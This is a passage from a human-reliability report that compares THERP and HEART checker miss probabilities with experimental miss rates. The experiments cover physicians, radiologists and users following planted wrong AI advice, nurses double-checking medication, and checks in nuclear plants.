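*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial of a remedy, in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and a numerical rating produced by three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

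That is about half of the 14-point adjusted loss in reasoning scores that the planted errors caused in the earlier trial, though the trials used different models and the comparison is loose. The traffic light acts as an alarm, so it can help only with errors that the three rating models detect. If all three make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the physician sees a reassuring signal beside a wrong diagnosis and may be less likely to question it. The trial measured overall scores, which don't show how often this happened.

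Explanations seem to help less. Stein describes a randomised study of clinicians in 13 US states in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from the level without AI. When the biased AI also explained its output, the loss was 9.1 points, which was not significantly smaller. Accurate AI raised accuracy by only 2.9 to 4.4 points. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models helped less-experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the benefit, and further analysis by the model did not restore it.

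### The 2023 mammography experiment

Older experiments used simpler advice, such as a single rating next to an image. In the best known of them, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of findings and suspicion of cancer. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports these results:

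| Experience | Right ratings when the suggestion was right | Right ratings when it was wrong | Wrong ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 75.2% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 54.5% |

The last column is an upper limit on how often the radiologists accepted the wrong suggestion, because they could also reject it and choose a different wrong rating. Some of these errors would have happened anyway, since about one rating in five was wrong even when the suggestion was right. This matters less for the event tree, because somebody may act on a wrong rating unless the radiologist corrects it.

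The experience gap is large, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Experience also doesn't protect people in every setting. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

The newer experiments show that wrong advice still misleads people when consulting it is optional, and that feedback can reduce its influence, at least over a few conversations. Jones and colleagues also found full conversations substantially more persuasive than a one-line hint stating the assistant's answer. The mammography results may therefore understate the influence of a system that can respond to a reviewer's objections.

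### People whose job is to check the output

The low miss rate in the opening paragraph comes from clinical notes produced by speech-recognition software. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, human checking reduced clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both percentages are shares of notes with at least one such error, about 12% of the faulty notes were still faulty after checking (7.8 ÷ 63.6).

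This figure is per note rather than per error. A note with four errors still counts as faulty if the reviewer corrects three of them, so the probability of missing a single error could be lower than 12%. However, nobody had planted the errors, so the count would exclude any that both the reviewers and the researchers missed.

Speech-recognition errors may also be easier to catch than those of a language model. A misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, and a clinician who was present at the consultation can check the note against her memory. More than half of the drafts were faulty, so reviewers had reason to expect errors. Reviewers have none of these advantages with a language model that writes fluent summaries and is usually right. *For the record* also warns that clinicians may find omissions particularly hard to spot, because they have to notice that something is missing.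 In one simulation, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) comes closer to review of a language model's output, because participants estimated the probability that the model's answer was right before and after interacting with it. They moved towards the model's answer less when it was wrong, which suggests that they noticed some of its weaknesses. But there was no evidence that people working with the model were more accurate than the model alone. In an exploratory analysis, participants who saw arguments for both possible answers did better on the questions the model had got wrong. The results are changes in stated probability and accuracy, so they don't give a miss rate.

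Records from clinics look less alarming, but they don't measure missed errors either. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York who received AI drafts of replies to patients. Overall use of the drafts was only 19.4%. People leave drafts unused for many reasons, such as because the tone is wrong or no reply is needed, and the figure doesn't show how many of the drafts they used contained errors.

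*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in working clinics, looked for signs that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classification analysis could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the trial planted no errors, and the analysis could have missed a few wrong statements in otherwise normal notes.

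No programmer reviewed generated code in these studies, and no lawyer checked a summary against a contract. Stein also finds that direct evidence on AI-assisted review of nuclear safety documents is still limited. An analyst assessing such work has to choose between high error rates for people who received wrong advice and one low error rate for people who corrected a different kind of draft.

### The studies compared

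Only the first three rows and the two "always wrong" figures from Jones and colleagues directly measure acceptance of wrong AI answers. The other figures measure wrong final answers, accuracy, or errors left after review. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Study | Participants and role | Wrong outputs | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | General users, offered advice (1,372 people in all three experiments) | Chatbot wrong on some problems | About 80% of wrong answers followed, once people had opened the chat | 54% of answers wrong without AI |
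| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Decision-makers, offered advice | 25% of trials | 61% of wrong advice followed | – |
| Jones and colleagues, first experiment, last question | 123 students, offered advice | 0 to 5 of 5 conversations | 82% gave up a right answer | About 40% expected by chance |
| The same, assistant always wrong | 37 of these students | First 4 conversations | 56% adopted the wrong answer in the first, 35% in the fourth | – |
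| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 44 physicians, offered advice | 3 of 6 cases | Accuracy of 76.1% over all cases; not a miss rate | 90.5% with error-free AI |
| *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* | 72 physicians, offered advice | 3 of 6 cases | Score 7.6 points higher with warning cues; not a miss rate | Same advice without cues |
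| Dratsch and colleagues, in *Augmentation or erosion?* | 27 radiologists, offered advice | 12 of 50 mammograms | 55% to 80% of ratings wrong | 18% to 20% wrong with right suggestions |
| Speech-recognition notes, in *For the record* | Reviewers correcting drafts | Errors in 63.6% of notes, none planted | About 12% of faulty notes still faulty | – |

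## How often do human checkers miss errors when no automation is involved?

Nurses checking medication alone missed about a third of the planted errors in a 2026 trial. That is more than three times the 0.10 miss probability THERP gives for a routine check with a written list. Other simulations with planted errors found similar or higher rates, so THERP's value looks too low for some kinds of checking even when no machine is involved.

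### Nurses checking for planted errors

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) reports a randomised simulation with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Each of its 41 sessions lasted two hours and put two nurses through two kinds of check, in random order. In single checking, one nurse checked the medication. In independent double-checking, each nurse separately checked the "five rights", such as the right drug and the right dose. The researchers had embedded errors in the medication sets, which gave 640 opportunities to detect an error across 1,160 doses. The shares missed, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

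| Nurses | One nurse | Two nurses checking separately |
|---|---|---|
| All | 33.7% (28.6 to 39.1) | 22.3% (18.1 to 27.1) |
| Less than five years' experience | 27.0% (19.3 to 36.4) | 33.0% (24.6 to 42.7) |
| More experienced | 36.8% (30.6 to 43.5) | 17.5% (13.2 to 23.0) |

The lowest miss rate, 17.5%, required two experienced nurses and was still above THERP's nominal value of 0.10. The rates for one nurse are all below THERP's upper bound of 0.5, so an analyst would have allowed for them by carrying that bound through the calculation, but not by using the nominal value alone.

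Errors were common in this trial, with more than one opportunity for every two doses. The industrial inspectors behind THERP's checker values did worst when defects were rare, so nurses might miss a larger share of rare errors. But a simulated patient can't be harmed, so some nurses may take more care on a ward.

Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, also tested nurses in a simulation. They planted two errors, a wrong vial and a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight. Double checks caught more errors than single checks, but many still went undetected. Only 7 of the 21 pairs assigned to double-check noticed the wrong dose, compared with 2 of the 22 assigned to single checks. The groups were small, so that difference could be due to chance.

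In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, nurses, healthcare assistants and physicians gave a simulated opioid dose in a setting with planted errors. Of the participants, 45% missed that the drug was wrong, 45% missed a documented allergy, 40% missed a mismatch between the names on the patient's wristband and in the record, and 37% missed that a drug had expired. Participants completed a median of only one of the seven steps in the double check. The miss rates therefore combine checks that failed with checks that participants skipped, which THERP treats separately.

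### How much a second checker added

Nurses working alone in the 2026 trial missed 33.7% of errors, and pairs missed 22.3%. If the two nurses in a pair had missed errors independently, pairs would have missed about 11% (0.337 × 0.337). If the first nurse missed errors at the same rate as a nurse working alone, the second missed about two thirds of the errors the first had missed (0.223 ÷ 0.337 = 0.66). THERP's equation for high dependence gives almost the same figure, 0.67.

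The match is partly luck, because early-career nurses detected 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first checker of two, a sign of social loafing. If first checkers missed more than 33.7%, the second nurses must have caught more than a third of the remaining errors. Some errors may also have been hard for everyone, which would produce the same pattern without one nurse influencing the other.

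The second check cut the share of errors missed by slightly more than half among experienced nurses, close to THERP's rule that a second checker misses half of the remaining errors. It had no detectable benefit among early-career nurses, so the THERP rule overestimated its value for them. Double-checking also took about five minutes longer per medication set.

Researchers had disputed the value of double checks for years before this trial. Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara (2012), in *Double checking the administration of medicines*, found 16 articles on the practice, only three of them quantitative. A later systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, still found too little evidence that double checks lead to fewer errors or less harm than single checks. In reply, PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers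 From Using Them* notes that none of the seven reviewed studies that tested the association found fewer errors with single checks. That is a fair argument for some benefit, but it doesn't provide a miss probability. PSQH also describes cases in which the second check made things worse because a more experienced second nurse talked the first out of acting on a suspected error.

Independent double checks also seem to be rare on wards. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, another systematic review, cites observations in which nurses complied with a double-checking policy more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse had already given the second some idea of what to expect, and those checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. An organisation can therefore record high compliance with double-checking and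 still get little benefit from the second person. The trial's 22.3% applies to independent double checks, which the observed nurses hardly ever did.

### Confidence without evidence in high-hazard industries

Watson and Sides argue that people in industries such as nuclear power trust two-person and independent checks despite a lack of evidence that these work. The nuclear and energy industries have several named techniques, including peer-checking, where a colleague watches a specific action, and independent verification, where someone confirms the result later. Watson and Sides found no evidence on how much any of them helps a plant reach the reliability it needs.

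They attribute part of this confidence to a belief that checking is simple. Managers who think so tend to blame a missed error on the checker's competence or the workplace culture, when the cause may be a badly designed task. An organisation may also add a check as a "knee-jerk" response to an accident, without asking how the check could fail.

At the British nuclear licensee, where checks had become habitual and staff assumed that someone else would spot any errors, Watson and Sides found other weaknesses:

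- staff differed widely in what they understood the names of the checks to mean;
- procedures and training documents described the checks inconsistently;
- people hesitated to question the work of someone senior to them;
- time pressure could lead people to overlook small differences or leave out checks.

Once two-person checks had become superficial, operators also took other safety-critical checks less seriously, especially independent verification. Similarly, if an organisation asks people to approve large amounts of trivial AI output, they could become less careful when checking important output.

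This evidence is limited because Watson and Sides measured no miss rate and worked for a consultancy that had developed a framework for improving checks. They observed that many human failures involved checking, but that could be true even if checkers rarely missed errors. Suppose a plant checks every task, the staff make 1,000 errors, and the checkers catch 990. All ten errors that get through will involve a failed check, although the checkers missed only 1%. The licensee's records show that checks failed, and the interviews and documents suggest why, but none of these sources shows how often checkers missed errors.

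Watson and Sides' central claim was nevertheless reasonable in 2018, and the 2026 nursing trial supports it. They recommend improving checks rather than abandoning them, using short checklists that specify what to check and against which source, training that explains what failure the check is meant to prevent, and regular reviews of whether the check works.

### What the NRC's data collection records

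The NRC has gathered error data to support its newer HRA methods. The draft edition of *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, sorts the results from nuclear plants, simulators, other industries and laboratory experiments into 27 tables. The table on recovery, which covers actions that correct earlier errors, contains descriptions of events. It does not systematically collect measured probabilities that could replace THERP's 0.10, because the NRC's general method had no mature model for crediting recovery.

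Xing and colleagues give a recovery rate of 0.7 (12 ÷ 17) for a set of 17 failures, mostly from plant outages. Scheduled tests revealed nine of the failures, three were found by chance, and the other five were discovered only when somebody needed the equipment. The rate apparently counts the three chance discoveries as recoveries.

The corresponding miss rate is 29%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 56%. It rises to 47% if the lucky discoveries are counted as misses. Neither figure is a good estimate for a person reading someone else's work, since most of the successful detections came from testing equipment. The true miss rate could also be higher, because the set excludes failures that were never discovered.

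In one event, three valves in a safety system were left closed with their power disconnected after a leak test, and the test procedure had no instruction to restore them. Operators found the problem the next day while following a different procedure. Xing and colleagues see no dependence between the error and its discovery, because the discovery came later, under a separate procedure, and probably involved different people. A reviewer who reads an AI system's answer as soon as it appears usually lacks two of these favourable conditions, the delay and the separate procedure.

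Xing and colleagues treat a lack of peer-checking as a condition that can make errors in the original task more likely, much as HEART treats a lack of independent checking. For example, they note that nobody checked the pilots in an experiment on reading aircraft dials, where 7% of readings were wrong even in the best conditions. That figure is the pilots' own error rate and does not measure how many of the wrong readings a colleague would have caught.

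### Pharmacies and data entry

Pharmacy records have a similar limitation. *Trends in dispensing errors reported in Finnish community pharmacies in 2015–2020* covers 19,550 reported errors. Patients discovered 50% of them, relatives 7%, and pharmacy staff 30%. More than half of the reported errors therefore got past the pharmacies' own checks.

This does not show that pharmacists miss more than half of all dispensing errors, because some errors are never reported. A pharmacist who notices a wrong box before handing it over may replace it without reporting it, which would make the checks look worse than they are. Errors that nobody noticed are also missing from the reports, which would make the checks look better than they are. A seeded-error test would avoid both problems.

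The usual safeguard in data entry is to type everything twice and compare the versions. Nakata's *Improving Human Reliability On Checking* cites an estimate that this procedure misses 10% to 15% of typing errors. The comparison can't reveal an error that is typed the same way both times. Comparing the answers of two AI systems could fail in the same way if both systems make the same mistakes.

### Comparing is easier than judging

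The word "checking" covers tasks of very different difficulty. Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What are we doing when we double check?*, divide what nurses call checking into three activities:

- *Checking* in the strict sense means comparing information from two sources, such as a prescription and the label on a bag.
- *Generating information* means producing a value, for instance by calculating a dose or counting pills. Comparing that value with someone else's is then a check.
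- *A plausibility review* means using one's own knowledge to judge whether something is right, such as whether a drug suits the patient.

Douglass and colleagues planted two errors, and fewer nurses caught the wrong dose than the wrong vial. Nurses could find the wrong vial by comparing, but they needed their own knowledge to recognise the wrong dose. Pfeiffer and colleagues think this difference may be the main explanation, although the two scenarios also used different drugs.

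They also discuss an earlier simulation of chemotherapy that separates the activities more clearly. Ten nurses checked a colleague's infusion pumps with an existing checklist and with a revised one. The revised list contained an explicit instruction to compare the patient's wristband with the drug label, and a general reminder to stop and ask whether the order made sense. The shares of errors missed were:

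| Kind of error | Errors planted per checklist | Existing checklist | Revised checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump set wrongly | 60 | 10% | 20% |
| Wrong patient | 20 | 85% | 20% |
| Label does not match the order | 20 | 55% | 40% |
| Unsuitable clinical decision | 30 | 100% | 100% |

Nurses missed 10% to 20% of errors, close to THERP's value of 0.10, when the list specified exactly what to compare. They missed about half when the only instruction was to compare the label with the order. No nurse caught an unsuitable clinical decision, with or without the reminder to think. The sample was small, but the difference between missing 10% and missing 100% is too large to attribute to chance.

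Pfeiffer and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to switch from mechanical comparison to critical thought in the middle of a check, and they propose doing the two at separate times or in separate places. For example, a reviewer of an AI-written contract summary could first compare every date and amount with the contract, then judge the legal reasoning in a second reading.

Human judgement can be reliable. Xing and colleagues cite records from nuclear plants in which a written procedure listed some control actions in the wrong order. Operators worked out the right order from their professional knowledge and went wrong once in 1,200 times. But the procedure was familiar and contained the same error every time. An AI system can produce a different error in each document, so its reviewers have less chance to learn what to look for.

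### Which of these does AI review resemble?

Reviewing AI output can involve all three activities. Reviewers make comparisons when they look up a notice period in the contract, or when they search the summary for each clause of the contract, which is how they would find a missing penalty clause. They generate information when they add up a column of figures again. They review plausibility when they decide whether a diagnosis is sound or a legal argument holds. Reviewers who have only the output can do little except judge its plausibility, even when the error is a simple wrong number.

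THERP's checker values are for checks that require no interpretation, so they can apply only to checks that only involve comparing things. An organisation can make errors in these checks less likely to be missed by changing the question it asks. Nakata describes a "yes bias" in checklists, where people who nearly always answer "yes" come to expect it and stop looking carefully. He proposes questions that nobody can answer by guessing. "What notice period does the contract give, and on which page?" is harder to guess than "Is the notice period correct?". Nakata gives practical examples but no measurements, so an analyst can't say how much such a question reduces missed errors.

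Independence is harder to achieve in comparisons than in calculations. A second person can count pills without knowing the first count, but anyone who compares two documents has to read one first, which creates an expectation about the other. Pfeiffer and colleagues consider independence unimportant for plausibility reviews and would rather give people a quiet place to think. Their view seems doubtful for AI output, because a language model can supply persuasive reasons for a wrong answer and so influence the checker's judgement.

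Miss rates in the tens of percent are common without any automated aid, at least in medication checks and in industrial inspection, where inspectors missed 10% to 70% of defects. However, unaided students missed only 3% of the critical events in the simulated flight task, which was scored leniently. None of these experiments tested people reviewing code or spreadsheets. For the tasks they covered, a miss probability of 0.10 is close to the best result for a well-specified comparison and too low for a check that requires judgement. A high miss rate among reviewers of AI output therefore establishes automation bias only if people reviewing similar work without the AI system's influence miss fewer errors.

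## How large is the gap between the tables and the experiments?

In most of the experiments, people missed or followed wrong output three to eight times as often as predicted by THERP's nominal value of 0.10 for a routine check. The ratio depends heavily on which THERP value the analyst uses. It reaches 80 with the value of 0.01 for hands-on checking and is close to 1 with the value of 0.55 that THERP's equations give at high dependence. These ratios are meaningful only for results expressed as misses per error, and many published results use a different measure.

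### One set of reviews, six percentages

Suppose 20 people review 50 AI outputs each, or 1,000 in all. The AI system is wrong on 100 of them, five per reviewer. The reviewers approve all 900 correct outputs and fix the 60 errors they notice but miss the other 40.

Suppose also that the reviewers wrote down their own answer to each question before seeing the system's. On the 100 items the system got wrong, 85 of their answers were right, but they switched to the system's wrong answer on 25 of those. On the other 15 misses, the reviewers' first answers were also wrong.

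Researchers could report this behaviour in at least six ways:

| What the researchers report | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors missed, as a share of errors present | 40 ÷ 100 | 40% |
| Wrong outputs approved, as a share of all outputs | 40 ÷ 1,000 | 4% |
| Answers changed from right to wrong, as a share of all answers | 25 ÷ 1,000 | 2.5% |
| Fall in accuracy, compared with people who had an error-free system | 100% − 96% | 4 points |
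| Fall in accuracy on the 100 wrong outputs, compared with people working alone | 85% − 60% | 25 points |
| Reviewers who missed at least one error | 18 ÷ 20 | 90% |

Only the 40% is comparable with a checker value in THERP, and it is four times the handbook's 0.10. An analyst who used the 2.5% instead would wrongly conclude that these reviewers did four times better than THERP predicts.

Analysts can convert some of the other figures by dividing the fall in average accuracy by the share of outputs that were wrong, because the fall is spread over all the items. Here, a fall of 4 percentage points divided by 0.10 gives 40%. This result is exact only because people with the error-free system made no mistakes.

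Physicians in the first ChatGPT trial got an estimated 38% or so of the altered cases wrong. This figure uses the same conversion (14.4 points ÷ 0.5), plus the 9.5% error rate of physicians with error-free advice. It includes physicians who never opened the advice. If they made up 30% of the group and also had a 9.5% error rate, those who opened the advice got about half of the altered cases wrong.

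A count of answers changed from right to wrong is harder to convert to a miss rate. The analyst has to know what share of the system's outputs were wrong and divide by that share. The result is only a minimum, 25% in the invented set, because the count leaves out people who were wrong from the start. Suppose that every change followed wrong guidance in the medical studies where clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. If the guidance was wrong in half of the cases, clinicians missed at least 12% to 22% of the errors. If it was wrong in 12% of cases, they missed at least 50% to 92%.

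The share of people who miss at least one error grows with the number of errors each person faces. If everyone misses each error independently with probability *m*, the share who miss at least one of *k* errors is 1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*. With *m* at 0.4, that is 40% for one error and 92% for five. The share also depends on how the misses are spread between people. If 20 reviewers each face five errors and make 40 misses in total, the share could be anywhere from 40%, if eight reviewers miss all five, to 100%, if every reviewer misses two.

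In Skitka's flight task, at least 36 of the 39 aided participants (over 90%) followed two or more wrong directives, although the probability of missing an error was 65%. In the process-control experiments by Manzey and colleagues, the results come from one wrong diagnosis per person, so the share of people who erred equals the share of errors missed.

### Ratios to THERP's values

The table below divides the observed rates by four of THERP's values. It includes nurses who checked medication alone, without any automation, for comparison.

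| People and errors | Observed rate | ÷ 0.01, hands-on check | ÷ 0.10, routine check with a list | ÷ 0.23, moderate dependence | ÷ 0.55, high dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers of speech-recognition notes, per faulty note | 0.12 | 12 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Process control, second experiment | 0.125 | 13 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Flight task with crews, unannounced events | 0.31 | 31 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
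| Nurses checking alone, no automation | 0.34 | 34 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Students with an assistant that was always wrong, fourth conversation | 0.35 | 35 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Physicians with planted errors, estimated above | 0.38 | 38 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Flight task, unannounced events | 0.41 | 41 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Process control, first experiment | 0.43 | 43 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Flight task with crews, wrong directives | 0.54 | 54 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
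| Radiologists with wrong suggestions, upper limits | 0.55 to 0.80 | 55 to 80 | 5.5 to 8.0 | 2.4 to 3.5 | 1.0 to 1.5 |
| Students with an assistant that was always wrong, first conversation | 0.56 | 56 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, wrong recommendations | 0.61 | 61 | 6.1 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Flight task, wrong directives | 0.65 | 65 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Chatbot users, wrong answers they had looked up | 0.80 | 80 | 8.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

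The ratio depends more on the choice of table value than on the choice of experiment. Changing the table value from 0.01 to 0.55 divides every ratio by 55, while the highest observed rate is less than seven times the lowest. Two analysts could read the same experiments and disagree about whether THERP is too optimistic because one assumes hands-on checking and the other assumes high dependence.

The ratios in the hands-on column are the least relevant to ordinary review. They would apply if an analyst misused THERP by crediting someone who read an output as if they had taken a measurement.

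The close match at high dependence is weaker support for THERP than it looks. The equation cannot give less than 0.5 at that level, so it will roughly match any experiment in which people missed about half of the errors. It overestimates the miss rate in the speech-recognition notes by a factor of more than four. An analyst who had assumed high dependence would not have been badly wrong about most of these experiments, but that doesn't mean dependence caused the misses. The nurses missed a third of the errors with no machine to depend on.

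THERP's value for a routine check without written materials, 0.20, may also be a fair comparison, because participants who solved puzzles or talked to a chatbot had no checklist of points to verify. The two rates from the flight task are 2.1 and 3.3 times that value, and the chatbot users' rate is 4 times that value.

People without an aid had failure rates of 3% in the flight task and 7% in the first process-control experiment, both below THERP's value of 0.10. That value was therefore too high for them and too low for people with an aid, although the unaided participants were operating a system rather than checking anyone's work.

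### Which rates fall within THERP's bounds?

THERP's bounds for the 0.10 value are 0.05 to 0.5 in the 1980 draft, and an error factor of 5 would make them 0.02 to 0.5. Eight of the 14 rows above fall within either range:

- both process-control experiments;
- the unannounced events in both flight-task experiments;
- the speech-recognition notes;
- the nurses;
- the estimate for the physicians;
- the students' fourth conversation with the assistant that was always wrong.

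The other six error rates are above 0.5. They include the rates for following wrong directives in both flight-task experiments, so THERP's range covers the omission errors in Skitka's work but not the commission errors.

If the bounds are roughly the 5th and 95th percentiles, as Bell and Swain describe them, only about one rate in 20 should be above 0.5. Six of the 14 rates here are above 0.5, and none is below the nominal 0.10. These rates are too high for 0.10 to be right on average for this kind of work. The count is only a rough guide, because some rows come from the same experiment and several researchers chose conditions in which they expected people to err.

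Every rate in the table falls within the draft bounds for a check without written materials, but those bounds, 0.10 to 0.9, are so wide that almost any result would.

An analyst can use the bounds to adjust the estimate as well as to express uncertainty. In HPOG's example, a person selects the wrong control from a row of similar ones, with a probability of 0.003 and an error factor of 3. The analyst may multiply the probability by up to 3 if conditions are worse than average, or divide it by up to 3 if they are better. With an error factor of 5, an analyst who judged the conditions of AI review to be as bad as the handbook allows could raise the estimate from 0.10 to 0.5. The flight-task rates would then be 0.8 and 1.3 times the estimate. However, the analyst would have to recognise that the conditions are bad, which is difficult when the system is usually right and the office is quiet.

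### Ratios to HEART's values

HEART gives a wider range of ratios because its task types differ widely. The next table uses four observed rates: the speech-recognition notes (0.12), the two kinds of error in the flight task (0.41 and 0.65) and the chatbot users (0.80). The adjusted values include the two conditions from the worked example (misjudged risk and a lack of diverse information).

| HEART value | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
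|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type D, simple but rapid or inattentive: 0.09 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 7.2 | 8.9 |
| Type D, adjusted: 0.43 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Type E, routine and practised: 0.02 | 6 | 21 | 33 | 40 |
| Type E, adjusted: 0.095 | 1.3 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 8.4 |
| Type H, accurate automated supervisor: 0.00002 | 6,000 | 21,000 | 33,000 | 40,000 |
| Type H, adjusted: 0.000095 | 1,300 | 4,300 | 6,800 | 8,400 |

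The ratios for type H come from applying its HEART value to a situation that the description of type H excludes, so they measure the effect of choosing the wrong type rather than an error in HEART.

The adjusted value for type D is almost exactly the 41% of unannounced events that participants missed. The match is a coincidence, because the conditions and their proportions describe an invented reviewer of contract summaries. The same adjustment raises the value for type E only to 0.095, so an analyst who classed the review as routine, well-practised work would have predicted less than a quarter of those misses.

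### Detection and residual risk diverge

An analyst who uses 0.10 assumes that reviewers catch 90% of errors. The flight-task participants caught 59% of the unannounced events and avoided 35% of the wrong directives. How serious the difference is depends on whether one compares the errors caught or the errors that remain:

| Share the analyst assumes is caught | Share actually caught | Assumed ÷ actual share caught | Actual ÷ assumed residual risk |
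|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (miss probability 0.01) | 59% | 1.7 | 41 |
| 99% | 35% | 2.8 | 65 |
| 90% (miss probability 0.10) | 59% | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 35% | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| 45% (miss probability 0.55) | 59% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 45% | 35% | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Raising the assumed detection rate from 90% to 99% barely changes how much the analyst overstates detection, but it makes the understatement of residual risk ten times worse. An assumed rate of 45% is too low for the unannounced events and slightly too high for the wrong directives.

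An organisation deciding whether to pay for review needs to know the share of errors caught. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, it would pay for about 11 reviews per error caught at the assumed detection rate of 90%, but about 17 at 59% and 29 at 35%. Review might still be worth the money at those rates. An organisation deciding whether the system is safe enough to use needs to know how many errors remain, which would be 41 at 59% or 65 at 35%, instead of the expected 10.

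### How accurate are HRA methods on other tasks?

A fourfold or sixfold error is less alarming in an HRA estimate than in a measurement of length, because HRA estimates are much less precise. Kirwan published the results of the best-known test of THERP and HEART in 1997. *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) describes its design. Thirty experienced analysts had two days to assess 30 errors whose actual probabilities Kirwan knew, nearly all from observation of real plants or simulators. Ten used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used JHEDI, another British method.

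*Estimating the impact of label design*, which applies HEART to drug labels, reports that the estimates of 23 of 30 analysts correlated significantly with the actual values. On average, 72% of an analyst's estimates were within a factor of ten of the actual value, ranging from 60% to 87% across analysts. The analysts were also poor at judging which of their estimates were accurate.

By this standard, an estimate passes even if the observed rate is 4.1 or 6.5 times as high. But a factor of ten is a very weak test of the 0.10 value, because even a reviewer who approved everything unread would have an error rate within that range. The test is stricter for lower values. HEART's nominal 0.02 for type E and THERP's 0.01 both fail it for each of the two rates from the flight task.

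Kirwan's tasks also differ from most AI review. They mainly involved maintenance errors in skilled or rule-based work, and he excluded tasks that required people to reason from their own knowledge. Even so, Boring and colleagues report that analysts had trouble applying THERP consistently to tasks involving thought or diagnosis, and trouble choosing the generic task type in HEART. An analyst assessing a reviewer of AI output faces both problems.

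Smaller tests gave similar results. In Zimolong's simulated factory, 48 people supervised machines that they had to shut down for maintenance. Their probability of failing to do so in time was 0.029, compared with a THERP estimate of 0.016 or 0.024, depending on the adjustment. The observed rate was 1.8 or 1.2 times the estimate, but the participants received no false information. Maguire compared HEART estimates for helicopter tasks such as landing and hovering with US Army accident records, adjusted for unreported errors. The two agreed within a factor of ten.

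Analysts also disagree with each other. In an exercise that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in the 1980s, 15 teams assessed human errors at a German nuclear plant. In the last part of the maintenance exercise, the organisers gave every team the same fully specified event, in which staff fail to detect that part of a valve has not closed. The estimates still differed considerably, because teams took their values from different THERP tables or from different rows of the same table. The exercise had no observed error rate to compare the estimates with, so it could not test their accuracy. The NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006) names inconsistency between practitioners as a frequent criticism of HRA.

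### ASEP estimates and operator examinations

The largest set of observations comes from the simulator examinations that licensed nuclear operators take. Gore, Dukelow and colleagues (1995) used results from February 1991 to December 1992 in *A Limited Assessment of the ASEP Human Reliability Analysis Procedure*. ASEP, the Accident Sequence Evaluation Program procedure, is a simplified version of THERP. Examiners graded 4,071 critical tasks as pass or fail, and operators failed 45 of them (1.1%).

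Four experienced examiners and an HRA specialist used ASEP to estimate the probability of failure for a random sample of 162 tasks. Scaled up to the full set, their estimates implied 89.4 failures, about twice as many as occurred. Given the uncertainty in the comparison, the ratio could be anywhere from roughly 1.2 to 4. The overestimate was partly intended, because Swain, who wrote the procedure, made it somewhat pessimistic to allow for causes of error that an analyst might overlook.

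Gore and colleagues also assessed all 45 failed tasks and sorted the results by the size of the estimate:

| ASEP estimate for the task | Average estimate | Failures | Observed failure rate | Estimate ÷ observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.0219 | 0.011 | 25 | 0.0090 | 1.2 |
| 0.0220 to 0.0423 | 0.032 | 16 | 0.019 | 1.7 |
| 0.0492 to 0.1880 | 0.076 | 4 | 0.0094 | 8.1 |

ASEP's estimates of failure probability were nearly right for the tasks it rated easiest and far too high for those it rated hardest. The ratio of 8.1 for the hardest tasks is imprecise because it depends on four failures, but even with ten failures the estimate would have been three times too high. A separate test found evidence that the estimates correlated positively with the true failure probabilities, so they gave some indication of which tasks were harder.

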